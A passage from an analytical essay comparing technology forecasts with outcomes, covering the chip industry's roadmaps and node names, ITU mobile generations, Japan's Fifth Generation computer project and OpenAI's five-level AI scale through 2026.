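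The limit was heat, which a transistor produces each time it switches. The power it uses rises in proportion to the clock speed and to the square of the voltage. For decades engineers lowered the voltage as they shrank the transistors, so a chip could run faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. Moore had counted on this in 1965. But a transistor that switches on at a very low voltage also leaks current when it is off. The 2001 table projected a drop to 0.4 volts by 2016, whereas processors that year needed about twice that or more.

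Gargini says that Intel's Prescott processor reached a physical limit of 115 to 130 watts. From 2005 manufacturers put several slower processors, called cores, on a chip instead of one faster one, which helps only with work that programmers can split up. Kahng had told a summer school in 2002 that clock speed could not keep doubling with each generation, partly because half of the past gain had come from making each step do less work, and designers were running out of ways to do that. The table in the same talk still listed clock speeds up to 28.8 GHz. Later editions of the roadmap cut the expected growth to about 8% a year and then to 4%, according to a comment in *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*.

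### The late machine and the wafer nobody made

Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) prints chips with light of a much shorter wavelength than earlier machines used. In 2001 it was one of several options for the 65 nm generation, planned for 2007. *ITRS lithography roadmap* (Neisser and Wurm, 2015) reported that pilot machines existed but that their output and reliability were improving more slowly than expected. Manufacturers were using EUV in volume by about 2018.

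Engineers kept half-pitches shrinking on schedule by getting more out of the older 193 nm light. They shone it through a film of water and printed a single layer in several passes. Kahng's list of options for the 45 nm generation did not include the water method. The roadmap had deliberately avoided favoring any one technology, and its record supports that choice, since it predicted how fine the lines would be much better than which machine would print them.

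The planned move to 450 mm wafers failed despite having more organised backing than most forecasts. Manufacturers make chips on round slices of silicon called wafers, and widening them from 300 to 450 mm would give 2.25 times the area. *Intel, Samsung, TSMC Reach Agreement for 450mm Wafer Manufacturing Transition* (2008) announced that three of the largest chip makers would aim to start the transition in 2012. They formed a consortium with others in 2011. Intel pulled back in 2014 with its factories underused, according to SemiWiki, and TSMC left later. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) reported that by the end of 2016 the members had decided the time was wrong and ended the work.

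The equipment suppliers seem to have had little reason to hurry the move to 450 mm wafers. They had paid for much of the previous change of wafer size, and this time they would have had to redesign nearly every machine for a handful of customers, who could then make the same number of chips with fewer machines.

### How "7 nm" stopped meaning 7 nm

Chip makers name each generation, or node, after a length, which the roadmap defined in 1994 as the half-pitch of the tightest layer. Shrinking that length to 0.7 of its old value halves the area, so the names followed the sequence 130, 90, 65, 45, 32 and 22 nanometres. By 2001 the ITRS had noted that transistor gates were shrinking faster than the half-pitch, so one number no longer described the whole chip. Later, designers also gained density by changing the shape and layout of transistors, and companies kept multiplying the name by 0.7 whether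 or not the lines had shrunk that much.

The IRDS lithography group set the names beside the measurements in 2020. The figures from 2022 onwards were forecasts.

| Industry name | Year | Tightest wiring half-pitch | Gate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | 2018 | 18 nm | 20 nm |
| "5" | 2020 | 15 nm | 18 nm |
| "3" | 2022 | 12 nm | 16 nm |
| "2.1" | 2025 | 10 nm | 14 nm |
| "1.5" | 2028 | 8 nm | 12 nm |
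| "1.0 eq" | 2031 | 8 nm | 12 nm |

In the last two rows the number in the name falls by a third, but neither length changes. In 2021 Intel renamed a version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7" to match what competitors were calling similar chips. Gargini blames companies for choosing whichever definition suited them, and calculates that the most advanced chips of 2023 were at about 12 nm by the original definition. A 7 nm chip does pack in more transistors than a 10 nm chip from the same maker, so the name still works as a version number, but it is useless for checking a forecast. Intel was selling chips labelled 22 nm by 2012, four or five years ahead of the 2001 roadmap, but measured by half-pitch that generation arrived about on time.

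Forecasts of when transistors would stop shrinking have been too early so far. The final ITRS expected further shrinking to become uneconomical in 2021, according to HPCwire, and Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reported that its successor put the end at about 2024. TSMC has since sold three versions of its 3 nm process. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports that the research centre imec expects the spacing between transistor gates to keep shrinking until 2030, though new generations now take about three years.

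### Did the chip roadmap make itself come true?

The roadmap cannot have started the trend, since chip complexity had doubled every year from 1959 to 1975 without one. It may have helped to keep the trend going once a new generation needed dozens of suppliers to be ready together. The ITRS says it was written in the spirit of a challenge, to identify what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law. Its top rows were set partly to counter the caution of its own working groups. Kahng listed "requirement" against "prediction" as one of the tensions in the exercise.

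In the late 1990s, new chip generations arrived every two years, not every three as the roadmap had scheduled. Each firm may have read the published dates as when its rivals would be ready and tried to beat them. If so, the roadmap spurred firms to move faster more than it set their schedules. Gargini gives a different reason for Intel's haste, which is that the company had lost the memory business to Japanese firms and sped up its generations to sell new processors sooner.

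The failed predictions are better evidence of how far a roadmap can make itself come true. Chipmakers all planned for faster clock speeds and ran into the same heat problem. Large firms publicly committed to 450 mm wafers, but the equipment makers saw too little benefit for themselves in building the machines.

### Mobile generations and the ITU's calendar

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, publishes a target date and a list of requirements for each generation of mobile networks. Its member governments agree on frequencies at conferences held every three or four years. Engineers from operators and manufacturers then write the specifications, since 1998 mostly in a joint body called 3GPP, and submit them to the ITU for approval.

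| Generation | Year the ITU aimed at | First commercial service | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3G | About 2000 | October 2001, Japan | +1 |
| 4G | About 2010 | December 2009, Sweden and Norway | About 0 |
| 5G | 2020 | April 2019, South Korea and the United States | −1 |

These errors are much smaller than those for driverless cars. The real forecast was the dates, because the order of the generations is weak evidence of foresight. The ITU always gives its next set of requirements the next number, and 5G could hardly have come before 4G.

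Some of the accuracy came from loose thresholds. The ITU's target for 4G was a peak of 1 gigabit per second for users who were barely moving, and the first networks sold as 4G fell well short of it. In December 2010 the ITU accepted that companies might use the term for these networks, and even for improved 3G. By the original requirements, 4G was several years late. Operators began selling 5G almost two years before the ITU approved the standards. South Korea's three operators launched theirs ahead of schedule, at 11 p.m. on 3 April 2019, to start a few hours before the American operator Verizon. Their first customers included hand-picked celebrities, and ordinary customers could sign up two days later.

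Even so, millions of people were using 5G within a year. Networks need phones, and manufacturers are reluctant to design phones for a network that may not exist, so a shared date helps even if it is arbitrary. Governments reinforced the date by auctioning frequencies, often on condition that the buyers built networks by a deadline.

### What 5G was for

In 2015 the ITU described three uses for 5G, and two years later it set numerical requirements for them.

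| Use | Requirement | What operators mostly sold by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast broadband | 20 gigabits per second at peak, 100 megabits in ordinary use in dense cities | Phone contracts and home broadband by radio |
| Ultra-reliable links with low delay | 1 millisecond over the radio link, 99.999% reliable | Private networks for some factories, ports and mines |
| Very large numbers of devices | 1 million per square kilometre | Meters and trackers, mostly on technology from the 4G era |

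Of the three uses planned for 5G, only fast broadband became a mass product. This includes home broadband over 5G, which succeeded in the United States, where T-Mobile and Verizon together had more than 13 million such customers by autumn 2025. Remote surgery and factory robots on public networks, regular features of 5G presentations in the late 2010s, remained demonstrations or small projects.

The hurry to launch is part of the reason. In 2017 3GPP brought forward a version of 5G that used new radio equipment with an existing 4G core, the central computers that route traffic. That was enough for faster downloads, but low-delay services generally need a 5G core, and fewer than a third of the operators selling 5G had one running for the public by the end of 2025. Weak demand probably mattered more. A factory with a cable or good Wi-Fi has little reason to pay for a guaranteed delay of a millisecond.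 For sensors, 3GPP already had two cheap 4G technologies from 2016, which it counted towards the 5G requirement.

Even the use of 5G that succeeded was slower than advertised. In May 2023 the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus a total of 33.6 billion won (about $25 million) for exaggerating their 5G speeds. They had advertised 20 gigabits per second, the ITU's peak figure, which a phone could reach only in ideal conditions. The average speed in 2021 was 0.8 gigabits per second. The highest speeds require very high frequencies that carry only short distances, and the government had already begun taking those frequencies back from operators that had built about a tenth of the required stations.

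Korean 5G was still a good network. Its average speed of 0.8 gigabits per second was eight times the ITU's requirement for ordinary use in a dense city, although this comparison overstates the margin because the requirement applies to the slowest users. The regulator objected to companies advertising a laboratory maximum as the speed customers would get.

### What kept the dates

Both industries had targets that outsiders could measure. An engineer can measure a chip's half-pitch under a microscope or time a download, whereas an SAE driving level depends on what the manufacturer says it intended. But measurable targets don't guarantee accurate forecasts. A 2004 roadmap for quantum computing, also cited in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, forecast 50 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, by 2012. IBM didn't announce a machine of that size until 2017. The forecasters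 had assumed solutions that nobody had yet developed.

Chip and telephone companies also had to move together, because none could build the next generation alone. A carmaker, by contrast, could miss its own announced date without disrupting its suppliers' or rivals' plans. A common schedule gives firms a reason to be on time, as long as they all expect to gain from it. The move to 450 mm wafers stalled because the firms that would have borne the cost did not expect to gain.

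Physics set the outer limit, and that limit could change during the life of a roadmap. In 1992, line widths had decades of room left because they were still thousands of atoms across, while clock speeds had about ten years. The tables gave both the same smooth curve, and only the colour of the cells suggested that clock speeds had less room.

The uses promised for 5G also needed customers. 3GPP could schedule the release of a specification for one-millisecond links, but it could not ensure demand for them. The ITU has since named the next generation IMT-2030 and given it six uses, including sensing and AI. On this record, the first commercial 6G service will probably launch within a year or so of 2030, but it is less certain that all six uses will thrive.

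## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

Computer makers counted generations long before mobile operators did, and they counted by components. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces the usual list from a Japanese official. The first generation used vacuum tubes (valves), the second used transistors and the third used integrated circuits. Large-scale integration, which put thousands of components on a chip, counted as generation three and a half, and denser chips counted as the fourth.

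The generation labels were mostly applied in retrospect. Gaines explained in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (1984) that IBM had in effect defined the early generations by launching new families of machines. The count became unclear once IBM stopped making sharp breaks between families. Gaines quotes the computer scientist Saul Rosen, who pointed out that, judged by components alone, the Cray-1 supercomputer belonged to the third generation and a trivial hobby computer to the fifth.

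In 1974, the consultant Frederic Withington forecast that a fifth generation of computers would begin in 1982 and use magnetic bubble memories and laser holograms, but ordinary chips beat both. He was more accurate in predicting that people would use the machines to help with operating decisions.

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, defined the fifth generation differently, as computers that could reason from stored knowledge, whatever their components. Its committees met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981, and it presented the result to foreign researchers at a Tokyo conference in October 1981. MITI forecast that these machines would succeed ordinary computers. Only one generation was still to come, so there was no order of future generations to predict.

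The ministry wanted Japan to lead in computing after decades of catching up. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an anonymous history of the project, one official also expected a severe shortage of programmers by 1990. Gaines thought the plan made commercial sense because chip factories would soon produce more than professional buyers could use, and the consumers who might buy the rest would need a computer that anyone could use. Japanese writing was another reason, because its roughly 3,500 characters do not fit on a keyboard, and speech or handwriting input seemed to be the solution.

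### The bet on logic

In 1982, MITI and the computer makers set up an institute called ICOT to run the project. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference from knowledge bases as the central function of future computers. ICOT's researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The later Semantic Web used a similar approach.

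One rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find Hana's grandchildren, the computer finds her children and then their children. Each application of a rule counts roughly as one logical inference, so ICOT measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS).

The researchers also hoped that logic would make it easier to use many processors at once. When there are two ways to answer a question, two processors can try one each. Splitting the work is harder when two conditions must both hold. One processor can look for Hana's children while another looks for people who have children, but their results must have the same person as Y.

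ICOT began with the language Prolog, which tries one rule at a time and backs up when a rule fails. Kazunori Ueda then designed a language for parallel machines, in which each rule starts with a test. Once a rule passes its test, the program commits to it and abandons the alternatives. Ueda's language became the core of KL1, which the project used from then on. KL1 made parallel programs much easier to coordinate, but it lacked Prolog's automatic search through alternatives, which was a large part of logic's appeal for reasoning.

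### The plan and its targets

| Phase | Years | Aim | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | ¥8 billion |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | ¥22 billion |
| Final | 1989–92 | Complete prototype | About ¥25 billion |

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and had a staff of around 100 young engineers. The budget was modest for a project with such a reputation, amounting each year to less than 1% of what Japan's electronics industry spent on research.

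The prototype was to have a thousand processors and run at between 100 million and 1 billion LIPS. ICOT's first workstation, finished in December 1983, ran at about 30,000. To reach 100 million LIPS, each processor had to be only a little over three times as fast as that workstation, because most of the speedup was to come from running a thousand of them in parallel.

The plan published in 1982 also had targets for what people would do with the machines, which Gaines lists:

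- translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translators
- a typewriter that took dictation, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words
- a system that answered questions, with 5,000 words and 10,000 rules
- a program that played the board game Go at amateur grade 1

In 1984, Gaines thought that the targets for speech and question answering were not very demanding, and that the translation target was manageable for technical texts. He was an outsider who had gone through the plan project by project, yet he was as wrong as the planners.

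### What the project reached

The prototype met its speed target. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) credits the use of many processors for reaching 100 million LIPS, and another measurement gave about 150 million, near the bottom of the planned range. ICOT also wrote most of an operating system in KL1, about 133,000 lines, although many computer scientists had thought logic unsuitable for writing one. The final phase took four years instead of three, a short delay compared with those in the carmakers' promises, and the extra year went to evaluation and improvements.

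*International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems 1992 Demonstrations* (1992) lists applications for laying out chips, comparing proteins, diagnosing faults in industrial plants and proving theorems. These were serious research, but far from a cheap translator or a dictation machine for the office.

Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's research director, said in 1992 that the planners had removed translation and most pattern recognition from the practical goals before the project started, according to KubeDojo. This was not only an excuse after the fact. Creative Computing (1984) had reported that he thought it unrealistic to expect, within ten years, the applications described in a bestselling book by the American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum, such as better catches for fishing fleets. Yet *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (Fuchi, 1987), presented at a translation conference,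 described logic programming as "extremely well suited" to handling human language, which gave outsiders some reason to keep expecting a translator.

Bibel argues that checking a basic research project against its original targets would be "rather meaningless". He adds that ICOT met all its core milestones and dropped some less central topics for good reasons. That is fair if the core was a fast machine and a language to program it, but choosing the central targets afterwards can make most plans look successful. As worded in 1982, the project met its hardware target but not the application targets that had made it famous.

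### Why so few people used it

Even friendly reviewers found little practical use. Bibel put the economic impact in 1992 at "probably close to zero", though he expected it to become large. In *Report on FGCS Project*, Gallaire wrote that he had never believed in the grander aims but had expected some real use by the end. He was disappointed that Japan's computer makers, which had lent the project their engineers, did not seem to be using the results.

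Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist whose work had influenced ICOT's choice of language, thought the applications showed that the approach was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives. He blamed a lack of time and the artificial setting, in which the programs were not written by the people who needed them. Bibel claimed that logic sped up the writing of software by orders of magnitude. He cited the amount of software ICOT wrote in two and a half years, but did not compare it with what another method would have produced. As a test, Gallaire suggested writing a routine program, such as a payroll package, and comparing its cost and speed with those of ordinary software.

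ICOT's special hardware was probably the larger problem. Its software ran properly only on its own machines, so few outsiders could try it until a follow-on project that began in April 1993 moved KL1 to ordinary computers. ICOT's figures show the speed of its individual processors quadrupling every three years when running programs in sequence, but the number of components on ordinary chips was growing at the same rate. A special machine needs a much bigger advantage over ordinary ones to justify its cost. Bibel, who still believed in such machines, conceded that general-purpose computers might catch up before a specialised one was ready.

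### Friends of the project

The foreign reviews come mostly from people with a stake in the field. According to ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992), the organisers expected reviews from leading overseas scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged this ten-year project". Fuchi chaired the workshop. Shapiro, who spoke there, compared it to psychological warfare against the two MITI officials present, as one logic programmer after another praised the project and urged them to extend ICOT. He then wondered whether such uniform opinions might be right.

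Bibel admitted that his sympathy for the project might have biased him, and Gallaire had run a European laboratory with similar aims, so their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise. Tick, who had worked at ICOT, reports in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign researchers called the vision a great success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure.

Bibel and Gallaire's strongest argument for the project is that it trained people. Bibel counted hundreds of young researchers from companies and universities who learned the latest computer science through ICOT and met foreign colleagues. Gallaire was sure that Japanese firms would use these skills once they started building parallel computers. That is plausible, but neither man could know in 1992 what the researchers would do later, and both were judging how well the project had taught their own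 subject.

### The money abroad

The announcement affected foreign budgets much more than the computer market. Gaines wrote that it "shocked a drowsy West". Japan had already overtaken Western firms in cars and memory chips, and in 1983 the US Office of Technology Assessment treated the project as part of the same challenge, KubeDojo reports. American computer firms depended on customers who could not easily abandon their existing software, and a new kind of computer could weaken that advantage.

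| Programme | Money | Link with the Japanese plan | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States, 1983–93 | $1 billion | Officials cited it as a challenge | Military uses |
| MCC, United States, from 1982–83 | Member companies' fees | Firms began organising within months of the Tokyo conference | Sharing research costs; competing with IBM |
| Alvey Programme, Britain, 1984–90 | About £350 million | A British delegation attended the conference | Weak domestic industry |
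| ESPRIT, European Community, from 1984 | About 1.5 billion ECU in its first phase | Fear of Japanese competition in general | Fear of American competition; wish for joint European research |

Bibel calls MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT direct consequences of the Japanese project. He was arguing that a project's merit lies in everything that would not have happened without it, so a generous count helped his argument.

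The link to the Japanese project is clearest for Britain's Alvey programme. In October 1981 the Department of Industry sent civil servants, academics and businesspeople to Tokyo to attend the Fifth Generation conference and explore working with the Japanese. The government then set up a committee under John Alvey, whose 1982 report led to the programme. MCC, a research company owned by American computer and chip makers, also followed quickly, but its members had reason to pool their research anyway, because none of them could match IBM's spending.

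The US National Research Council later judged that the Japanese announcements helped stimulate the Strategic Computing Initiative, according to KubeDojo. They seem to have been only one cause, because the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had its own aims, which were to build a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. ESPRIT has the weakest link to the Japanese project, because it grew out of talks between the European Commission and a dozen large electronics firms, which worried about American companies as much as Japanese ones.

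Together the three government programmes cost several times as much as the Japanese project that had alarmed their sponsors. They would probably have existed without it, though smaller or later. Some of the money also went into the same logic-based approach that the Japanese project had taken. Bull, ICL and Siemens opened the Munich laboratory that Gallaire ran, which worked on logic programming, and MCC started Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense as logical rules.

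### How computers learned to converse

| Target of 1982 | A system that roughly met it | Years after 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation with 10,000 words | Dragon NaturallySpeaking, 1997 (in English) | 5 |
| Go at amateur grade 1 | Several programs, about 2009 | 17 |
| Cheap, mostly accurate translation | Google Translate with neural networks, 2016 | 24 |
| General question answering | ChatGPT, 2022 | 30 |

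The dates are rough, especially for translation, because the plan did not define 90% accuracy. Google had offered free translation since 2006, but its translations between Japanese and English were poor until 2016. Dictation came first and open conversation last, although Gaines had thought both were well within reach.

None of these systems drew inferences from a knowledge base. Dragon's software learned from recordings which sounds go with which words, and which words tend to follow one another. The Go programs played thousands of random games from each position and chose the moves that won most often. Google Translate and ChatGPT use neural networks trained on very large amounts of text. In 1984, Gaines described neural networks as part of the "oversell" of the 1960s, and most AI researchers agreed with him. A planner in 1981 who followed expert opinion would have made the same mistake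 as ICOT.

This partly supports the verdict that the project had a good aim but took the wrong route. People did want computers they could talk to, but they bought personal computers in large numbers long before those could hold a conversation, because windows, icons and the mouse were easy enough to use. The problem of typing kanji also had a simpler solution. By the late 1980s, many Japanese offices had word processors that converted phonetic typing into the right characters.

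ICOT's other choice, parallel hardware, has held up far better. Chip makers turned to it once clock speeds stopped rising, and today's language models run on chips with thousands of small processors. The processors mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which is much easier to divide among them than logical inference.

Rival programmes may have done more for speech recognition than the Japanese project did. In the 1980s, DARPA funded the development of statistical speech recognisers at American universities and companies, partly under its Strategic Computing programme. Dragon Systems, which later sold NaturallySpeaking, was among the firms that received DARPA money.

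## OpenAI's five levels and dated milestones

OpenAI's executives showed their staff a five-level scale on 9 July 2024, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. OpenAI had yet to reach four of the levels, so their order was a forecast. Japan's planners had only one generation of computers left to forecast. OpenAI's leaders have since put dates on some of the abilities in the scale.

Axios printed the definitions of the five levels from an OpenAI document, while Bloomberg also described the levels in its own words.

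| Level | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can converse with people |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Spends several days taking actions for a user |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Comes up with new innovations |
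| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

Level 4, like Level 3, is much easier to reach under the document's wording than under Bloomberg's description, since even a program that checks a chemist's calculations aids invention.

OpenAI's executives and other senior leaders drew up the scale and called it a work in progress. They planned to show it to investors and others outside the company, collect comments from employees, investors and the board, and perhaps change it. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024) quotes OpenAI's 23 July post on X, in which the company said the levels would help "us and stakeholders" track progress and promised more soon. OpenAI does not seem to have published a fuller version since.

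Axios and Bloomberg both compared the scale to the SAE levels of driving automation. The two are alike mostly in their numbering, because at each higher SAE level the machine does more of one job, driving, while OpenAI's levels describe five different kinds of work.

The executives told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 but "on the cusp" of Level 2, and they were right. Two months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. But their claim was hardly a forecast, because at the same meeting they demonstrated a research project that OpenAI thought showed human-like reasoning, and Reuters was already reporting on Strawberry, the reasoning project that became o1. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, adds that being nearly at Level 2 was convenient for the company, since it was neither lagging behind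 nor alarmingly far ahead.

### Why the levels might come in order

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for the levels as vocabulary at DevDay, the company's developer conference, in October 2024. According to a transcript titled *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'*, he said his colleagues were trying to stop talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI] as one thing because the word had become "so overloaded". He said it used to be easy to say that a new system was not AGI, but it was getting harder. Five labels are more informative than one, because saying that a model reasons well but cannot yet act for several days describes it better than saying it is "not AGI".

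Each level also plausibly depends on the one before, because an agent has to get many steps right in a row. If a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes about 36% of its tasks without an error. At 99% per step, it completes about 82%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. A small improvement in reasoning at each step can therefore greatly increase the share of tasks an agent completes. McKay's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path* reports that Altman made a similar argument in September 2024, saying that the step from Level 1 to Level 2 had taken a while but that Level 2 would lead to Level 3 quickly.

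The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had noted in July that organisations manage without PhDs, made the same point about agents, since plenty of people act on someone's behalf without being able to solve problems at doctoral level. Babies also take actions well before they can hold a conversation. The critic called the five descriptions distinct applications or outcomes rather than levels, and thought the next big model might be an innovator that could not work alone for days, or an organisation that could not innovate.

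The two sides are partly talking about different things. The argument from dependence is that better reasoning makes better agents. That is true, but agents can improve before reasoning reaches doctoral level. The critic's argument is about thresholds, since a poor reasoner can still count as an agent if the threshold for agents is low. Settling the disagreement therefore requires dates, at least two for each level.

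### Reasoners and agents

On a loose reading, a Level 2 "reasoner" has to match people with doctorates on exam questions. OpenAI reported that o1 outscored the experts the company had recruited on a test of graduate-level science, and Altman said at DevDay that the company had "clearly" reached Level 2 with it. The presenter of the transcribed video agreed that it had become easier to write a reasoning problem that o1 passes and an educated adult fails than the reverse. He also gave reasons for doubt, including that o1-preview scored only 7.7% on SciCode, a test of programming problems from scientific research.

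A stricter threshold would require the ability to hold up across subjects and outside exams, and the best date for that is probably summer 2025. In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, without using tools. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which Altman compared to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. In mid-2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, predicted that AI would reach doctoral level in a year and a half, according to the news site The Decoder. Her forecast was about a year too late by the loose threshold and a few months too late by the strict one.

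Agents are much harder to date. In spring 2023, OpenAI released plugins that let ChatGPT do things such as send an email through another company's service. So "systems that can take actions" existed before o1, and more than a year before the executives presented their list.

"Several days" is a high but ambiguous bar. It could mean how long the agent keeps working or how long the same work would take a person, and a model that finishes three days' worth of work in an hour would pass only the second test. METR measures the second, and its latest figure of 27 hours is more than three working days. OpenAI reported less favorable results for its own coding agents in September. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents finished successfully.

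GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the same month, is better at ordinary office software than any of its predecessors. Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, describes it working across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports a demonstration in which it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while booking a tennis court. The demonstration is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model can work unsupervised for days. Autumn 2026 is about the earliest defensible date for agents in the strict sense, and it is still doubtful that they work unaided.

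The Decoder also reported a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, that reliable agents would take until GPT-6. The forecast looks good in hindsight, but OpenAI decides which model gets that name, so its branding could have made the forecast true or false.

### Innovators and the mathematics of 2025 and 2026

Level 4, "AI that can aid in invention," may describe AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind published the program and a large free database of predictions in July 2021, and biologists began using them to plan experiments and design drugs. On the loosest reading, Level 4 arrived before the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, which made Level 1 famous.

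FunSearch, which DeepMind announced in December 2023, came closer to inventing something. A language model writes short programs, a checker scores their output, and the best programs go into the next prompt for the model to improve. After many rounds, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest set mathematicians had found before had 496. In May 2025 its successor, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969. In both cases people chose the problem and wrote the checker, so neither system worked alone.

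On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Unlike FunSearch, it did so without an outside checker to steer it.

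Later that month OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind the proof. The complaint is fair, but it is a poor reason to deny that the AI produced the result, because human mathematicians build on earlier work too.

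Not all of the 2026 results meet the strict definition. In Fried's words, Astra "helped improve" a result on gaps between prime numbers, which suggests that it acted as a collaborator. Google DeepMind's agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory, under the guidance of mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026). OpenAI's manuscripts and the Yang–Mills proof make October 2026 a safe date for the arrival of innovators in the strict sense. Outsiders can rely on these theorems but not yet on the models that produced them, which are not on sale.

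One can still object that proving a conjecture is not invention. People had posed these problems, and a real innovator might be expected to choose its own. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to run a trial. In medicine and chemistry, the evidence for Astra consists of record test scores. If Level 4 requires an AI to conceive and develop a new drug or material by itself, whether AI has reached it remains open.

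### Organisations

No company has reached Level 5 yet. In an early attempt in 2023, researchers built ChatDev, a simulated software company in which copies of a language model played the chief executive, programmer and tester and wrote small programs. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, with people restocking the shelves, and the shop lost money.

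OpenAI is probably one of the best places to look for a real case, because its researchers have better agents than almost anyone and use them heavily. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour by mid-August 2026, whereas in May the agents had still run for less time in total than the people worked. Running time is a poor measure of output, though, since an agent can spend hours on something useless. High-level planning also made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale, pause or release a system. If agents work most of the hours but make none of the decisions, they are a large workforce inside an organisation that people run.

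### Scoring the order

| Level | Loose threshold | Reached | Strict threshold | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoners | Matches people with doctorates on exam questions | September 2024 | Does so across subjects and outside exams | About August 2025 |
| Agents | Takes actions through other software | Spring 2023 | Works for several days unaided | Autumn 2026 at the earliest |
| Innovators | Aids invention | July 2021 | Produces important new results alone | October 2026 |
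| Organisations | Runs a small business with some human help | Experiments only | Does the work of an organisation | Not yet |

Four levels form six pairs. One ordering, agents before organisations, is true by definition, because an AI could not do an organisation's work without taking actions over several days. The other five pairs are discussed below.

| Pair | Loose thresholds | Strict thresholds |
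|---|---|---|
| Reasoners before agents | Wrong | Right |
| Reasoners before innovators | Wrong | Right |
| Agents before innovators | Wrong | Too close to call |
| Reasoners before organisations | Right so far | Right so far |
| Innovators before organisations | Right so far | Right so far |

Three of the five answers change with the threshold. The three wrong answers in the loose column would mean that OpenAI had given two existing stages higher numbers than one that did not exist yet, as SAE arguably did with Level 4 and the Navia shuttle. They are not strictly failed forecasts, because agents and innovators of that sort existed before July 2024.

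OpenAI's result in the strict column looks good, with four pairs of levels in the right order and one undecided. Agents have to precede organisations, so only 12 orders of the four levels are possible. Two of those put reasoners first and organisations last, so a random guess would do as well about one time in six. But reasoners were almost finished when the executives wrote the list. Without them, only two pairs remain. One is too close to call, and the other is right only because nobody has built an AI organisation.

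Mixing the two sets of wording changes the result even more. If agents must work for days, as in Bloomberg's wording, and innovators only have to aid invention, as in OpenAI's document, agents came about five years after innovators. With the document's wording for agents and Bloomberg's for innovators, agents came more than three years before innovators. All of this wording dates from the same week in July 2024, so neither combination depends on hindsight.

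Most people who work on AI would probably use thresholds somewhere between the two, and these intermediate thresholds favor OpenAI most. By those thresholds, reasoners arrived in 2024 with o1, useful agents in 2025 with coding agents that could work for an hour or more, and innovators in 2026 with work in mathematics. This is a natural account, and the critic on the Effective Altruism Forum would have to admit that the big products came out in roughly the listed order, but people tend to choose thresholds like these after seeing the dates.

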